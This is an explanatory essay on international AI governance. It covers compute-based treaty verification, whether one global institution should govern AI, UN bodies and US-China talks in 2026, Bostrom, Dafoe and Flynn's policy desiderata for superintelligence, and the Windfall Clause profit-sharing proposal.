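For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If a treaty limited training to 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would know that this data centre could break the limit in under two weeks. They would still need to find out what the chips were doing, and their count would miss any chips that a government had hidden.

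Code and trained models are much harder to track because anyone who obtains them can easily copy them. An AI version of the Atomic Development Authority could guard its data centres as the original would have guarded uranium, but a thief could copy its best model and leave nothing missing. Chip controls would also fail if researchers found a way to build powerful AI with very little computing power, as *Foom & Doom 1* predicts.

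Brundage and colleagues thought broad bans on military AI were unlikely to work because the technology has so many uses, and they expected more from limits on particular applications. In their account, arms control tends to succeed when the line between permitted and forbidden weapons is clear, the weapon seems more horrible than useful, states can check on one another, and only a few states have to agree. They also warned that verification alone would not make developers responsible, since somebody still has to set the rules and act when a claim turns out to be false.

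### Should one institution do it all?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked to the history of trade, environmental and security agreements for an answer. By centralisation they meant the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. They weighed six considerations:

| Consideration | Favours one body? | Historical case |
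|---|---|---|
| Political power | Yes | Environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of conflict with WTO rules |
| Cost and participation | Yes | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements make it expensive to take part |
| Slowness and brittleness | No | The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
| Breadth against depth | No | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without Senate approval |
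| Forum shopping | Depends | Campaigners left a slow UN forum and won a landmine ban elsewhere |
| Coordination | Depends | Many separate trade agreements merged into the WTO, but over decades |

Forum shopping means choosing whichever institution is most likely to give the desired result. It helped campaigners against landmines, but powerful countries usually do it best. Rich states moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of poorer ones.

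A central body may fail to adapt to new circumstances, or an industry may capture it, since lobbyists have only one institution to win over. But a scattered system can also favour the powerful, who can afford to send people to every meeting.

Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks to show that central institutions are slow, but this is weaker evidence than some of their other cases. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%. Both rounds took place under the same central agreement, so the comparison is better evidence that adding countries slows talks than that centralisation does.

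Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of an institution matters more than whether there is one or many. A flexible central body with a manageable set of tasks could be valuable, but a bad one could block better efforts and be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected AI governance to remain scattered for now, and recommended monitoring whether the bodies contradicted one another, worked together, and filled gaps without being told to.

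The choice between one body and many is separate from Dafoe's question of how strong a body should be. A single forum for every country may have no power, and two rival countries can give each other's inspectors sweeping rights without involving anyone else.

### International bodies in 2026

The slow creation of an international scientific panel on AI supports the warning about central institutions. Canada and France proposed a panel in 2018, the United States blocked it at the G7 group of rich democracies in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD, whose members are also mostly rich countries. The UN's own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026).

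The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July. It warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may act too late if they wait for clear evidence. The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio added that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). Days later, governments, companies, academics and campaigners met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day UN meeting (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). By November, diplomats were preparing a second dialogue.

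The UN's panel assesses evidence and its Dialogue provides a place to talk, but neither sets standards that developers must meet. Both therefore fall short of even the weakest of Dafoe's four models.

Governments have also held a series of AI summits outside the UN. At the first, in Britain in November 2023, the United States, China and more than 20 other countries signed a declaration on AI risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

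National institutes do more technical work. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and the United States has a similar centre. Both test advanced models for dangerous abilities, which is close to the independent auditing that Brundage and colleagues recommended. But each institute answers to its own government, so a rival country has little reason to trust its findings.

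In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to CBS News (2026), the White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, a much wider sense than Bostrom's. The Chinese government calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

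### Are the conditions for cooperation better than in 2018?

Dafoe conjectured that states are more likely to cooperate on transformative AI when:

1. they all see a great deal to gain from an agreement, or to lose without one;
2. they otherwise trust one another;
3. they agree on what compliance means, which is easier if the rules are simple;
4. anyone can verify compliance easily and quickly;
5. a state that keeps its word is in little danger if another cheats, for example because the cheat would need a long time to gain an advantage; and
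6. states have little else to gain by cheating.

In 2018 he thought AI compared badly with other fields on the last four. He was more hopeful about the first, if governments came to see AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and about trust, because China and the West were on fairly good terms for rivals in an arms race. He also hoped researchers could make verification easier and cheating less dangerous.

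Governments now have more reason to see a shared interest, because they have the UN panel's warning and the two leading powers have agreed to discuss the risks. But awareness of danger is not enough to produce an agreement. Baruch told the UN in 1946 that it must choose "World Peace or World Destruction" (*The Baruch Plan*, 1946), and the talks still failed.

It is harder to say whether trust has grown. An incident channel is useful mainly to countries that fear each other's mistakes, so creating one is little evidence of trust. Governments also disagree about what an AI treaty should require. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes governments and companies as divided over the risks, the necessary safeguards and who should set them.

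Verification has improved more within companies than between states. Amodei and Altman have promised outside evaluators continuing access to their companies, but a dialogue and an incident channel do not give either the United States or China a right to inspect the other.

Cheating on an international agreement has probably become more dangerous. If Amodei is right that American companies are at most a year ahead of Chinese ones, a government that secretly broke the agreement might take the lead within months, so inspectors would have to catch it before then. The rewards for cheating are also larger now that AI is valuable to businesses and armed forces.

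These conditions favour modest agreements over a powerful global body. A country loses little by reporting an accident if its rival keeps quiet about one, but it could lose a great deal by halting its best AI project if its rival carries on.

### Would a global AI project be a singleton?

Some people still want a powerful global body. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would develop advanced AI while its member states banned such work everywhere else. In 2025 researchers at Forethought suggested a looser model based on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their investment, which gave the United States a majority at first.

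Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposed a draft treaty in November 2025 under which countries would limit the computing power used to train AI and keep their chips in monitored facilities. Nobody would build superintelligence for the time being. The treaty would need a strong verification body but no joint project.

People who study the 1946 plans disagree about their lessons. The campaign group ControlAI concludes in *Cold War to Code War* that governments resist giving up sovereignty even when it would benefit humanity, and that a plan for AI should make doing so politically easier. The blogger Signore Galilei suggests in *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, brought only partial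 measures.

If governments created a monopoly, it might become a singleton, the unchallengeable central power that Bostrom described. The Atomic Development Authority would not have been one, because it would have had no army or power to tax, and it would have spread its plants among countries so that those countries could defend themselves if it failed.

Superintelligence could remove that protection. An authority that had sole control of it might be able to defeat all its members together, whatever its charter allowed. It would be a singleton in practice, even if it never used its power. Spreading data centres around the world would help much less than spreading reactors, because whoever controlled the AI might disable the other sites before their hosts could react.

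Member states might keep control if the AI could run only when several of them consented. The singleton would then be the group of states that held the keys, provided they could act as one. This would be closer to Bostrom's democratic world republic than to his dictatorship, but people in countries without a key would have no more say than before. The states with keys could also agree to exclude everyone else.

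A verification body carries less of this risk because its members keep their own AI and can resist the body, but that independence also lets them break the rules. Dafoe's question about the "least infringing" arrangement is therefore partly about how much power an institution needs now and how much it should be able to take on later if the danger grows. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn called one answer "conditional stabilisation", in which strong control is available but used only if necessary.

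## Policy desiderata for a world with superintelligence

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) lists conditional stabilisation among twelve desiderata, or properties that policies and institutions should have as the world approaches superintelligence. Others concern who should share in the gains, how people should treat digital minds and how governments should make decisions. The chapter grew out of a 2016 paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. According to a reader's summary, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, the 2018 revision named the method the "vector field" approach and added much more material on decision-making.

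Bostrom and colleagues assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century, that cheap machines would replace almost all human labour, including scientific research, and that the economy would grow far faster than it ever has. They asked what these assumptions implied for policy, and did not try to show that superintelligence was likely.

### The vector field method

People disagree about how much weight governments should give to equality, liberty or animal welfare. Bostrom and colleagues did not try to settle such arguments. They asked how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change each person's existing priorities. If X is the weight someone gives a goal today, and Y is a set of special circumstances, the weight that person should give the goal in those circumstances is

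f_Y(X).

In mathematics, a vector field is a map with an arrow at every point. Here each point is a political position, and its arrow shows which way someone holding that position should move.

A conservative might give the goal of guaranteeing everyone an income a weight of 2 out of 10, and a socialist might give it 7. The conservative objects that a guarantee would take a large share of national income and discourage people from working. Superintelligence weakens both objections because the economy is far bigger and machines do most of the work. The socialist also has more reason to want a guarantee, since most people can no longer earn a wage. If f_Y adds 2 points to each weight, then f_Y(2) = 4 and f_Y(7) = 9. The weights are still 5 points apart, but both people would now accept a modest guarantee that requires a weight of at least 4.

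A libertarian who thinks all redistribution is theft has no reason to support more of it, however rich the world becomes. Someone who thinks people need work to give their lives meaning might even support less. If every ideology responds differently, f is only a "lookup table" with a separate entry for each, and the method fails. A commenter on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* raised a similar doubt, that the same facts may matter in barely related ways to someone who cares mainly about material consumption and someone who cares mainly about dignity and relationships.

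Bostrom and colleagues left out any advice that would harm everyone if everyone followed it. For example, AI might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to attack the other. Advice to attack more would then apply to both, but neither would want both to follow it.

The method indicates which way policy should change but not by how much, and it does not rank the desiderata when they conflict. Bostrom and colleagues aimed to be neutral among views and interests common "amongst influential actors", which is narrower than neutrality among everyone superintelligence would affect.

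They grouped the desiderata under four headings:

| Heading | Special circumstance | Desideratum |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | AI could vastly increase what people can produce | Expeditious progress |
| | AI could destroy humanity | AI safety |
| | Failures to cooperate could be catastrophic | Conditional stabilisation |
| | Change could outrun institutions | Non-turbulence |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk | Universal benefit |
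| | Great wealth makes generosity cheap | Epsilon-magnanimity |
| | Wealth and power could shift abruptly, and nobody knows to whom | Continuity |
| Population | Digital minds might suffer | Mind crime prevention |
| | Digital minds could multiply very fast | Population policy |
| Process | The problems are new, deep and technical | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding |
| | Events could move very fast | Speed and decisiveness |
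| | Existing norms could stop working | Adaptability |

### Efficiency

An outcome is inefficient if another possible outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Inefficiency is an especially serious problem with superintelligence because there is so much to gain, including better health, longer lives and eventually the resources of space. Expeditious progress therefore means that humanity should eventually achieve these gains, and that some should arrive soon enough for people alive today to enjoy them.

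These two aims can conflict, since a delay may make AI safer but some people will die while they wait. Bostrom and colleagues thought superintelligence might soon lead to medicine that stops people from dying of old age. Someone who has a 1% chance of dying in the next year and cares only about living to see this medicine would benefit from a one-year delay only if it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe by roughly one percentage point or more. For someone with a 10% chance of dying, the reduction would have to be about ten times as large. A person who cares mainly about future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction, because one year makes little difference to those generations.

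AI safety requires ways to control AI without too much expense, delay or loss of usefulness, and conditions that encourage developers to use them. Non-turbulence concerns the damage done when change is too fast for institutions. Legislators might rush through bad laws, or pass good ones that are soon out of date. The problem is worse between countries, which often need years or decades to agree on new rules.

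### Compensation for risk

Bostrom and colleagues argue for a desideratum of universal benefit: fairness entitles everyone alive during the transition to superintelligence, and anyone else it could harm, to some of the benefits if all goes well. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still share the danger.

They generalised the argument into a Risk Compensation Principle. When one party's activities put others at risk, policymakers should consider arranging compensation for the risk itself, especially if nobody could fully compensate the victims afterwards. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

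Any payment for that risk must therefore come either beforehand or in the futures where people survive. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5% and a person regards bearing it as a loss of $50,000. A payment that arrives only if humanity survives has a 95% chance of arriving, so to be worth $50,000 in advance it must be

$50,000 ÷ 0.95 ≈ $52,600.

Poor people usually accept less money for the same risk because they need money more, so this method could pay the girl in Azerbaijan far less than a banker. Bostrom and colleagues ask only for a "reasonable degree" of compensation or benefit-sharing, which avoids that result but leaves the amount open. Compensating the girl also doesn't mean she consented, since nobody has asked whether she would rather keep her safety.

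They also warned against applying the principle too strictly. If inventors had to pay for every risk they imposed but received nothing for the wider benefits of their work, they might abandon projects that would do far more good than harm. The Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extreme profits, is one way to deliver universal benefit.

### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

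The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) applies this idea to AI and concludes that, in a global context, an AI system would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned with human values.

The veil of ignorance in Bostrom and colleagues' argument is partly real, because nobody knows exactly when, where or by whom superintelligence will be built. Even a self-interested person therefore has a reason to agree now to share the gains. The agreement would work like insurance, with people giving up some of a possible fortune to avoid ending up with nothing.

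Forethought puts the choice in terms of the United States and China, which might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of everything. How strong this preference is depends on risk aversion. Economists often use an index that is 0 for someone who cares only about the average result and higher for someone more cautious. American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume an index of 1.4, which gives the formula

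satisfaction = −c^(−0.4),

where c is income. The values are negative, but only their order matters, and a number closer to zero is better.

Suppose five people each have an income of $10,000, and one of them, chosen at random, will gain another $1 million a year. With income in units of $10,000, each person's prospects are:

| Arrangement | Possible incomes | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
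| Winner takes all | 80% chance of $10,000; 20% chance of $1,010,000 | −0.83 |
| Equal sharing | $210,000 for certain | −0.30 |

Both arrangements give an average income of $210,000. But a guaranteed income of about $15,900 would give the same satisfaction as the gamble, so a 20% chance of an extra $1 million is worth only about $5,900 a year to each person, while the agreement to share is worth $200,000.

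Bostrom and colleagues make the same argument about power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, not even their own. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want everyone to keep some power or rights that nobody can take away.

The argument is weakest for the people whose agreement matters most, because someone who has fought to become a head of state or run a leading AI company may be much less cautious about power than most people. The girl in Azerbaijan would gladly agree, but she has almost no chance of winning, so the likely winners gain nothing by insuring her. Her claim rests on fairness, so universal benefit has to be a separate desideratum.

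The agreement must also bind the winner once the outcome is known. A country that has already won has no reason to share, so Forethought counts such agreements among the remedies that must be in place before superintelligence. The same applies within a country. Nearly all Americans might now agree that no small group should control their government, but people who start to think they will probably win will have less reason to support limits on their own power.

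Ordinary law may not be enough to enforce such a promise. A commenter on *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* argued that prison would hardly deter someone who expected either immortality or extinction within five years.

By 2026, there was already less uncertainty about who would develop superintelligence first than when the chapter appeared. A few American companies lead, with Chinese ones close behind, so most governments can be fairly sure that they will not win. The leading companies, and perhaps the United States and China, are still uncertain enough to benefit from a bargain to share power. The two governments have planned an incident channel, but this falls far short of such a commitment.

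### Epsilon-magnanimity

Epsilon-magnanimity means that if the world becomes extremely rich, at least a tiny share of its resources should go to widely acceptable goals that a limited amount of money can satisfy, such as ending poverty. Bostrom and colleagues call such goals "resource-satiable". Epsilon is the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small positive number.

For example, they asked how large the economy would have to be for 5% of it to give everyone an income of $40,000 a year. With the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, the incomes would cost

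7.6 billion × $40,000 = $304 trillion a year.

If that is 5% of world output, the whole economy must produce

$304 trillion ÷ 0.05 ≈ $6 quadrillion a year.

World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. The economy would therefore have to grow to about 75 times its 2017 size on the lower figure, or about 50 times on the higher one. Either would take about six doublings, which multiply output by 64.

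Output per person doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that pace six doublings would take about 210 years. Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, argued that after human-level AI the economy might double every year or even every month. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

The richer the world becomes, the less its generosity has to cost. Paying for the same incomes from a smaller share of output requires only a few more doublings:

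| Share given away | Economy needed | Compared with 2017 (market rates) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6 quadrillion | 75 times | about 6 |
| 1% | $30 quadrillion | 375 times | about 9 |
| 0.1% | $304 quadrillion | 3,750 times | about 12 |
| 0% | No economy is large enough | – | – |

A much richer economy would change what people should want from those in power. Suppose one possible leader is equally likely to give away 10% or nothing, while another is certain to give 0.1%. In today's economy the first looks better, because the average gift is 5% and 0.1% would hardly help anyone. In a rich enough economy, 0.1% would meet everyone's needs, while the first leader would have a 50% chance of giving nothing, which would be a disaster. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that reducing the chance of zero generosity would then matter more than increasing the average.

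They gave three reasons to want such a future. Many people alive today would prefer it, because it would satisfy goals that now go unmet only for lack of money. It also makes sense for anyone unsure which moral views are right, because honouring several of them would cost almost nothing. Finally, people who want to be generous, or at least not "a complete jerk", have reason to bring it about.

Experience gives some reason to doubt that people will act on weak concerns as they grow richer. In another of the paper's examples, a planner cares mainly about cheap meat but slightly about animals. The planner allows factory farming while the country is poor but discourages it once the country is rich enough. The world has grown much richer since the 1950s, yet people now kill more than 70 billion factory-farmed chickens a year, by Forethought's figures. The turning point may come at a much higher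 level of wealth, but habit and industries that profit from the status quo can also keep people from acting on a weak concern.

Five years later, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) returned to the idea with much larger numbers. He calculated that if one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, every human alive could have about ten solar systems. But he also gave reasons not to rely on this outcome. Humanity might not be able to claim so much of space, and generous people might change once they became unimaginably rich. Many people also want more than others have, a desire that greater total wealth cannot satisfy. And a government that finds the promise of galaxies unrealistic may still take desperate risks to avoid falling behind.

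The $40,000 calculation also assumes a constant population. If the population grew as fast as the economy, the income that 5% of output could provide for each person would not rise.

### Continuity

Bostrom and colleagues describe two ways superintelligence could change the distribution of wealth and power. Concentration makes it more unequal, until in the extreme one person or organisation owns everything. In permutation, people change places, so a person's wealth or power now is a poor predictor of their wealth or power later. Continuity means limiting concentration and permutation to what is necessary and keeping institutions stable enough for people to make and keep agreements.

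Some causes of an extreme reshuffle also appear in Bostrom's and Dafoe's other work: machines that shift income from workers to owners, a decisive strategic advantage for the first developer, and automated police and surveillance that let a regime survive without public support. Rapid change could also ruin established firms and enrich people who made lucky bets.

Diversifying may not fully prepare an investor for superintelligence, because some AI companies do not sell shares to the public and a new industry may become valuable before most people can invest in it. Even someone with a perfectly diversified portfolio could fall behind someone who put everything into the winning firm. Countries also cannot easily diversify their military power.

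Continuity is harder to justify to the poor than to the rich. Imagine ten people, one with $91 and the others with $1 each, who exchange their fortunes at random. Each person ends up with $10 on average. The nine poor people cannot lose, while the rich person loses $81 on average. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that such a reshuffling would benefit poor people on average, setting aside the harm from social disruption. They reply that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want less inequality, rather than for a few of the poor to swap places with the rich.

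That reply doesn't work for a poor person thinking of their own interests. Someone with little to lose has reason to oppose continuity unless the disruption itself would be very harmful. The method is less neutral here than it looks, because a desideratum that protects existing shares naturally appeals to people with large ones. Continuity is easier to defend alongside universal benefit and epsilon-magnanimity, which would leave the poor better off than a lottery would.

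### Digital minds

People who create digital minds might also mistreat them. Bostrom and colleagues call a computation that is wrong in itself, for example because it makes a conscious being suffer, a "mind crime". They give four reasons why society could allow such crimes without meaning to:

- Lawmakers are not used to considering the welfare of software, just as many people once laughed at laws against cruelty to animals.
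- Digital minds may have no face or voice with which to show distress.
- It may be unclear what harms them, since a mind unlike ours might not mind treatment that would hurt a person.
- Someone could cheaply create and mistreat enormous numbers of them.

A mind crime could also happen by accident. Developers often produce many versions of an AI agent during training, and nobody knows how sophisticated an agent must be before it can suffer. Mind crime prevention therefore covers how developers build AI as well as how people use it.

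Population policy concerns a danger Bostrom described in 2014, that digital minds might multiply until resources run short. A state can support children whose parents do not provide for them, but it could not promise the same support to software that can copy itself without limit. Bostrom and colleagues therefore favoured conditions on creating new minds, such as setting aside enough money for each to live well.

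Copying digital people could also destroy democracy. Suppose a country of 10 million voters gives a vote to one digital person, who then doubles in number every day. After 24 days there are nearly 17 million copies, who might all vote the same way. The society must deny some persons an equal vote, limit the creation of new voters, or let whoever can pay for the most copies win elections.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a version of unequal voting in which a person who creates another splits their vote with the new person, so each family of copies keeps the same total. Hanson suggested giving faster minds more votes, so nobody could gain influence by running many slow, cheap copies. But his proposal would favour minds that could afford faster computers.

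### Making decisions

The process desiderata concern how decision-makers think and act. They need to reason from first principles because old rules may fail in new situations. They need wisdom, which Bostrom and colleagues define as getting the most important things at least roughly right and being willing to abandon a mistaken plan. They also need enough technical understanding to judge what their experts tell them, including when those experts disagree.

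The desideratum of speed and decisiveness calls for the ability to change constitutions quickly and to impose worldwide rules much faster than countries usually negotiate and ratify treaties. It also allows the alternative of slowing AI development until ordinary decision-making can keep up. The waiting periods that Amodei proposed in November 2026 are a modest example of this alternative.

Adaptability means being willing to revise norms that no longer work. Consent, for instance, makes many acts acceptable that would otherwise be crimes, but it would justify much less if an AI "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or the approval of an AI guardian.

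Bostrom and colleagues treat political participation in the same way. People value it because it brings more information into decisions, ensures that different interests count, and is perhaps good in itself. A superintelligent AI might gather the information and predict everyone's preferences better than an election does. The case for participation would then depend on whether it is good in itself, and they say people might come to see it as "quaint and perverse" if it only made decisions worse. They offer this as an illustration rather than a prediction.

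### Does conditional stabilisation conflict with sharing power?

Superintelligence could help someone invent a weapon that is cheap, easy to build and able to destroy humanity. If a million people could each build one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 63%. Ordinary policing would not be nearly enough to prevent this, because it catches many criminals but not all.

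Under conditional stabilisation, someone should be able to take drastic action in time if a failure to cooperate would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This could mean setting up a singleton, closely monitoring people worldwide, or strictly suppressing dangerous technology and knowledge. Bostrom (2019) wrote in *The vulnerable world hypothesis* that a general ability to stabilise a vulnerable world would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

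The word "conditional" limits when someone may use this power, but the power has to exist before the emergency. Bostrom and colleagues mention preparing by improving existing global institutions or by preferring a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. Yet in discussing continuity, they name the same advantage as a possible cause of extreme concentration.

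Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a fatal failure to cooperate, and that a powerful stabiliser would prevent 80% of such failures. Creating it would reduce the risk by 8 percentage points. If permanent tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe, the stabiliser is worth creating if it has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyrant, but not if the chance is 10%. Nobody knows the real figures, and the stabiliser itself might decide whether an emergency had begun.

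The desiderata are compatible in principle but conflict in practice. Continuity rules out only "unnecessarily large" concentration of power, and several states could hold that power together, for example through an AI that runs only when all of them consent. But each additional party with a veto makes it harder to act in time, as well as making abuse harder. Slowing AI down would ease this conflict by allowing more people to take part in each decision, but making every country slow down might itself require a strong central authority.

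Broad participation has a weaker place on the list than continuity. None of the twelve desiderata requires that the public take part in decisions or be able to remove those who make them. But the same method could support such a requirement. If automated police free rulers from needing public support, an informal check on their power disappears, and anyone who values accountability should give it more weight than today. Bostrom and colleagues said their list was incomplete, so accountability would be a natural addition.

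### Critics of emergency power

Much of the criticism concerns the wider study of existential risk, including Bostrom's other work, but it applies to these desiderata too. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the field depended on a "techno-utopian" outlook that few people share. This outlook combines the hope of improving on human nature through technology, a duty to create as much happiness as possible, and an overriding concern for the distant future. In one survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of views that judge acts by their results, and only some of them would accept a duty to maximise happiness.

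Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, even a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who would be happy with that future has little reason to accept the part of the "expeditious progress" desideratum about humanity's full potential in space. The part about better health for people alive today is much easier to defend to a wide audience.

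They also feared that talk of extinction could justify dangerous emergency measures, and wanted the public to have more say in the field's recommendations. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) drew on international security studies to raise a similar worry. Leaders who declare an emergency claim the right to use exceptional means. If they do so on behalf of humanity, somebody has to decide who speaks for humanity and what threatens it. Hobson and Corry warned that this could put a "global security elite" in charge and strengthen existing inequalities between countries.

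Bostrom's 2019 paper contains a partial reply, since it presents his hypothesis as a way to weigh the risks and benefits of surveillance and world government rather than as a call for them now. But this does not answer Hobson and Corry's objection, which concerns what governments might do with the argument. Even the sympathetic *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* said that global surveillance seemed "terrible on the face of it" and that there were probably more limited ways to use it.

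The critics offer no quick way to stop a cheap weapon that could kill everyone. Public deliberation could help decide in advance what counts as an emergency, which powers it allows and when those powers end, but would be much less useful during one.

### Later uses of the desiderata

The chapter left concrete proposals to later research. In his 2025 paper, Bostrom compared several ways to organise AGI development against a set of desiderata. He favoured "open global investment", in which one or more companies build AGI under government regulation and people and governments around the world can buy shares. He described this as "basically the status quo", though with wider ownership and better protection for investors, and said he did not hold the view with great confidence.

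The plan relies heavily on continuity, because it uses existing property laws and company rules. Bostrom also argued that the plan would share the gains more widely than a project owned by the US government, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He compared the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient is about 0.96 for the national project, even if all Americans have equal stakes in it, and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

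Both figures are extremely unequal, and Bostrom acknowledged that people in poor countries would have very little influence. The girl in Azerbaijan would probably own no shares, so she would depend on taxes, charities or her government to pass on some of the gains. He also expected that if AI advanced quickly, regulation would be too slow and much would depend on the values and competence of the few people in key positions. Open investment would therefore do little to resolve the conflict between fast decisions and broad participation.

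Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* weighs similar considerations but gives more attention to limits on power. It finds that an international project would be more legitimate than an American government one, make a dictatorship less likely and probably include a formal agreement to share benefits. An international project might also have a larger lead over competitors, which would leave more time for safety.

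Researchers now study universal benefit as a subject in its own right, though often for reasons other than compensation for risk. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and Clare (2025) warn that the benefits of advanced AI may not spread widely by default. According to GovAI, which published the report, the motives they list for sharing include winning allies, gaining market share from China, and persuading countries to adopt common safety standards in return for access. These motives may persuade governments that would never pay such compensation. But a government that shares AI to win allies can leave out countries it doesn't need and can stop sharing when its interests change.

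## The Windfall Clause: how a profit-sharing commitment would work

A company that has signed a binding contract cannot stop sharing as easily as a government that shares for diplomatic reasons. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon, Flynn, Dafoe and two colleagues proposed a contract in which AI developers promise to give away part of their profits if those profits become extremely large relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The paper uses annual profits of 1% of gross world product as a rough threshold for a windfall. A shorter conference version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defines a windfall by its cause, as profits that no firm could earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. The contract itself would depend only on the amount of profit, which is easier to check.

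### From a passage in a book to a contract

Bostrom suggested the idea in *Superintelligence* as one way for a company to follow his common good principle. Shareholders would receive the profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and everything above it would go to all of humanity. He thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, because hardly any company would ever reach the ceiling. States could make a similar promise to share the excess if one country's economy exceeded, say, 90% of the world's.

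Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did not pursue it for years because they were unsure whether directors could legally commit to giving away their shareholders' money. Cullen O'Keefe took up the legal question as an intern in 2018, as he explains in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). He decided that the law was not a serious obstacle and that the harder questions were about how to design the clause. By the time the proposal appeared, he worked at OpenAI, which had helped fund it.

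The clause would put into practice the universal benefit that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn thought fairness required. O'Keefe and colleagues add that its payments would support people who lost their jobs to machines and make them less likely to back drastic responses. They also argue that the payments would limit how much wealth, and with it political influence, the shareholders of a few dominant companies could build up. The case for the clause doesn't require a confident forecast, because a company that never earns a windfall owes little or nothing.

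Like the agreements to share that Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn favoured, the promise has to come early, while no company yet expects to win and signing costs little. Some psychological evidence also supports asking early. *The Windfall Clause* cites an experiment in which people promised more when they committed in advance to "give if you win" than winners gave afterwards. The subjects were individuals, so the result applies at most to the people who make decisions for a company.

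A company might also sign for its own benefit. *The Windfall Clause* predicts that a signatory would gain goodwill from customers, attract researchers who care about the effects of their work, and face less risk that governments will seize or heavily tax its business. It cites a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. That correlation spans many kinds of business and does not show how much a promise about unlikely future profits would help recruitment.

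### How much a company would owe

The amount depends on what the authors call the windfall function. It works like a progressive income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit:

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of this slice that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| 0%–0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1%–1% | 1% |
| 1%–10% | 20% |
| 10%–100% | 50% |

For a company whose profit is 2% of gross world product, the first 0.1% is free, the next 0.9% carries the 1% rate, and the remaining 1% carries the 20% rate:

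(0.9% × 0.01) + (1% × 0.2) = 0.209% of gross world product.

This is roughly a tenth of its profit. If gross world product is $120 trillion, a round figure close to the size of the world economy in 2026, the function gives these results:

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Profit | Donation | Share of profit given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $600 billion | $4.8 billion | 0.8% |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10.5% |
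| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.17 trillion | 18.1% |

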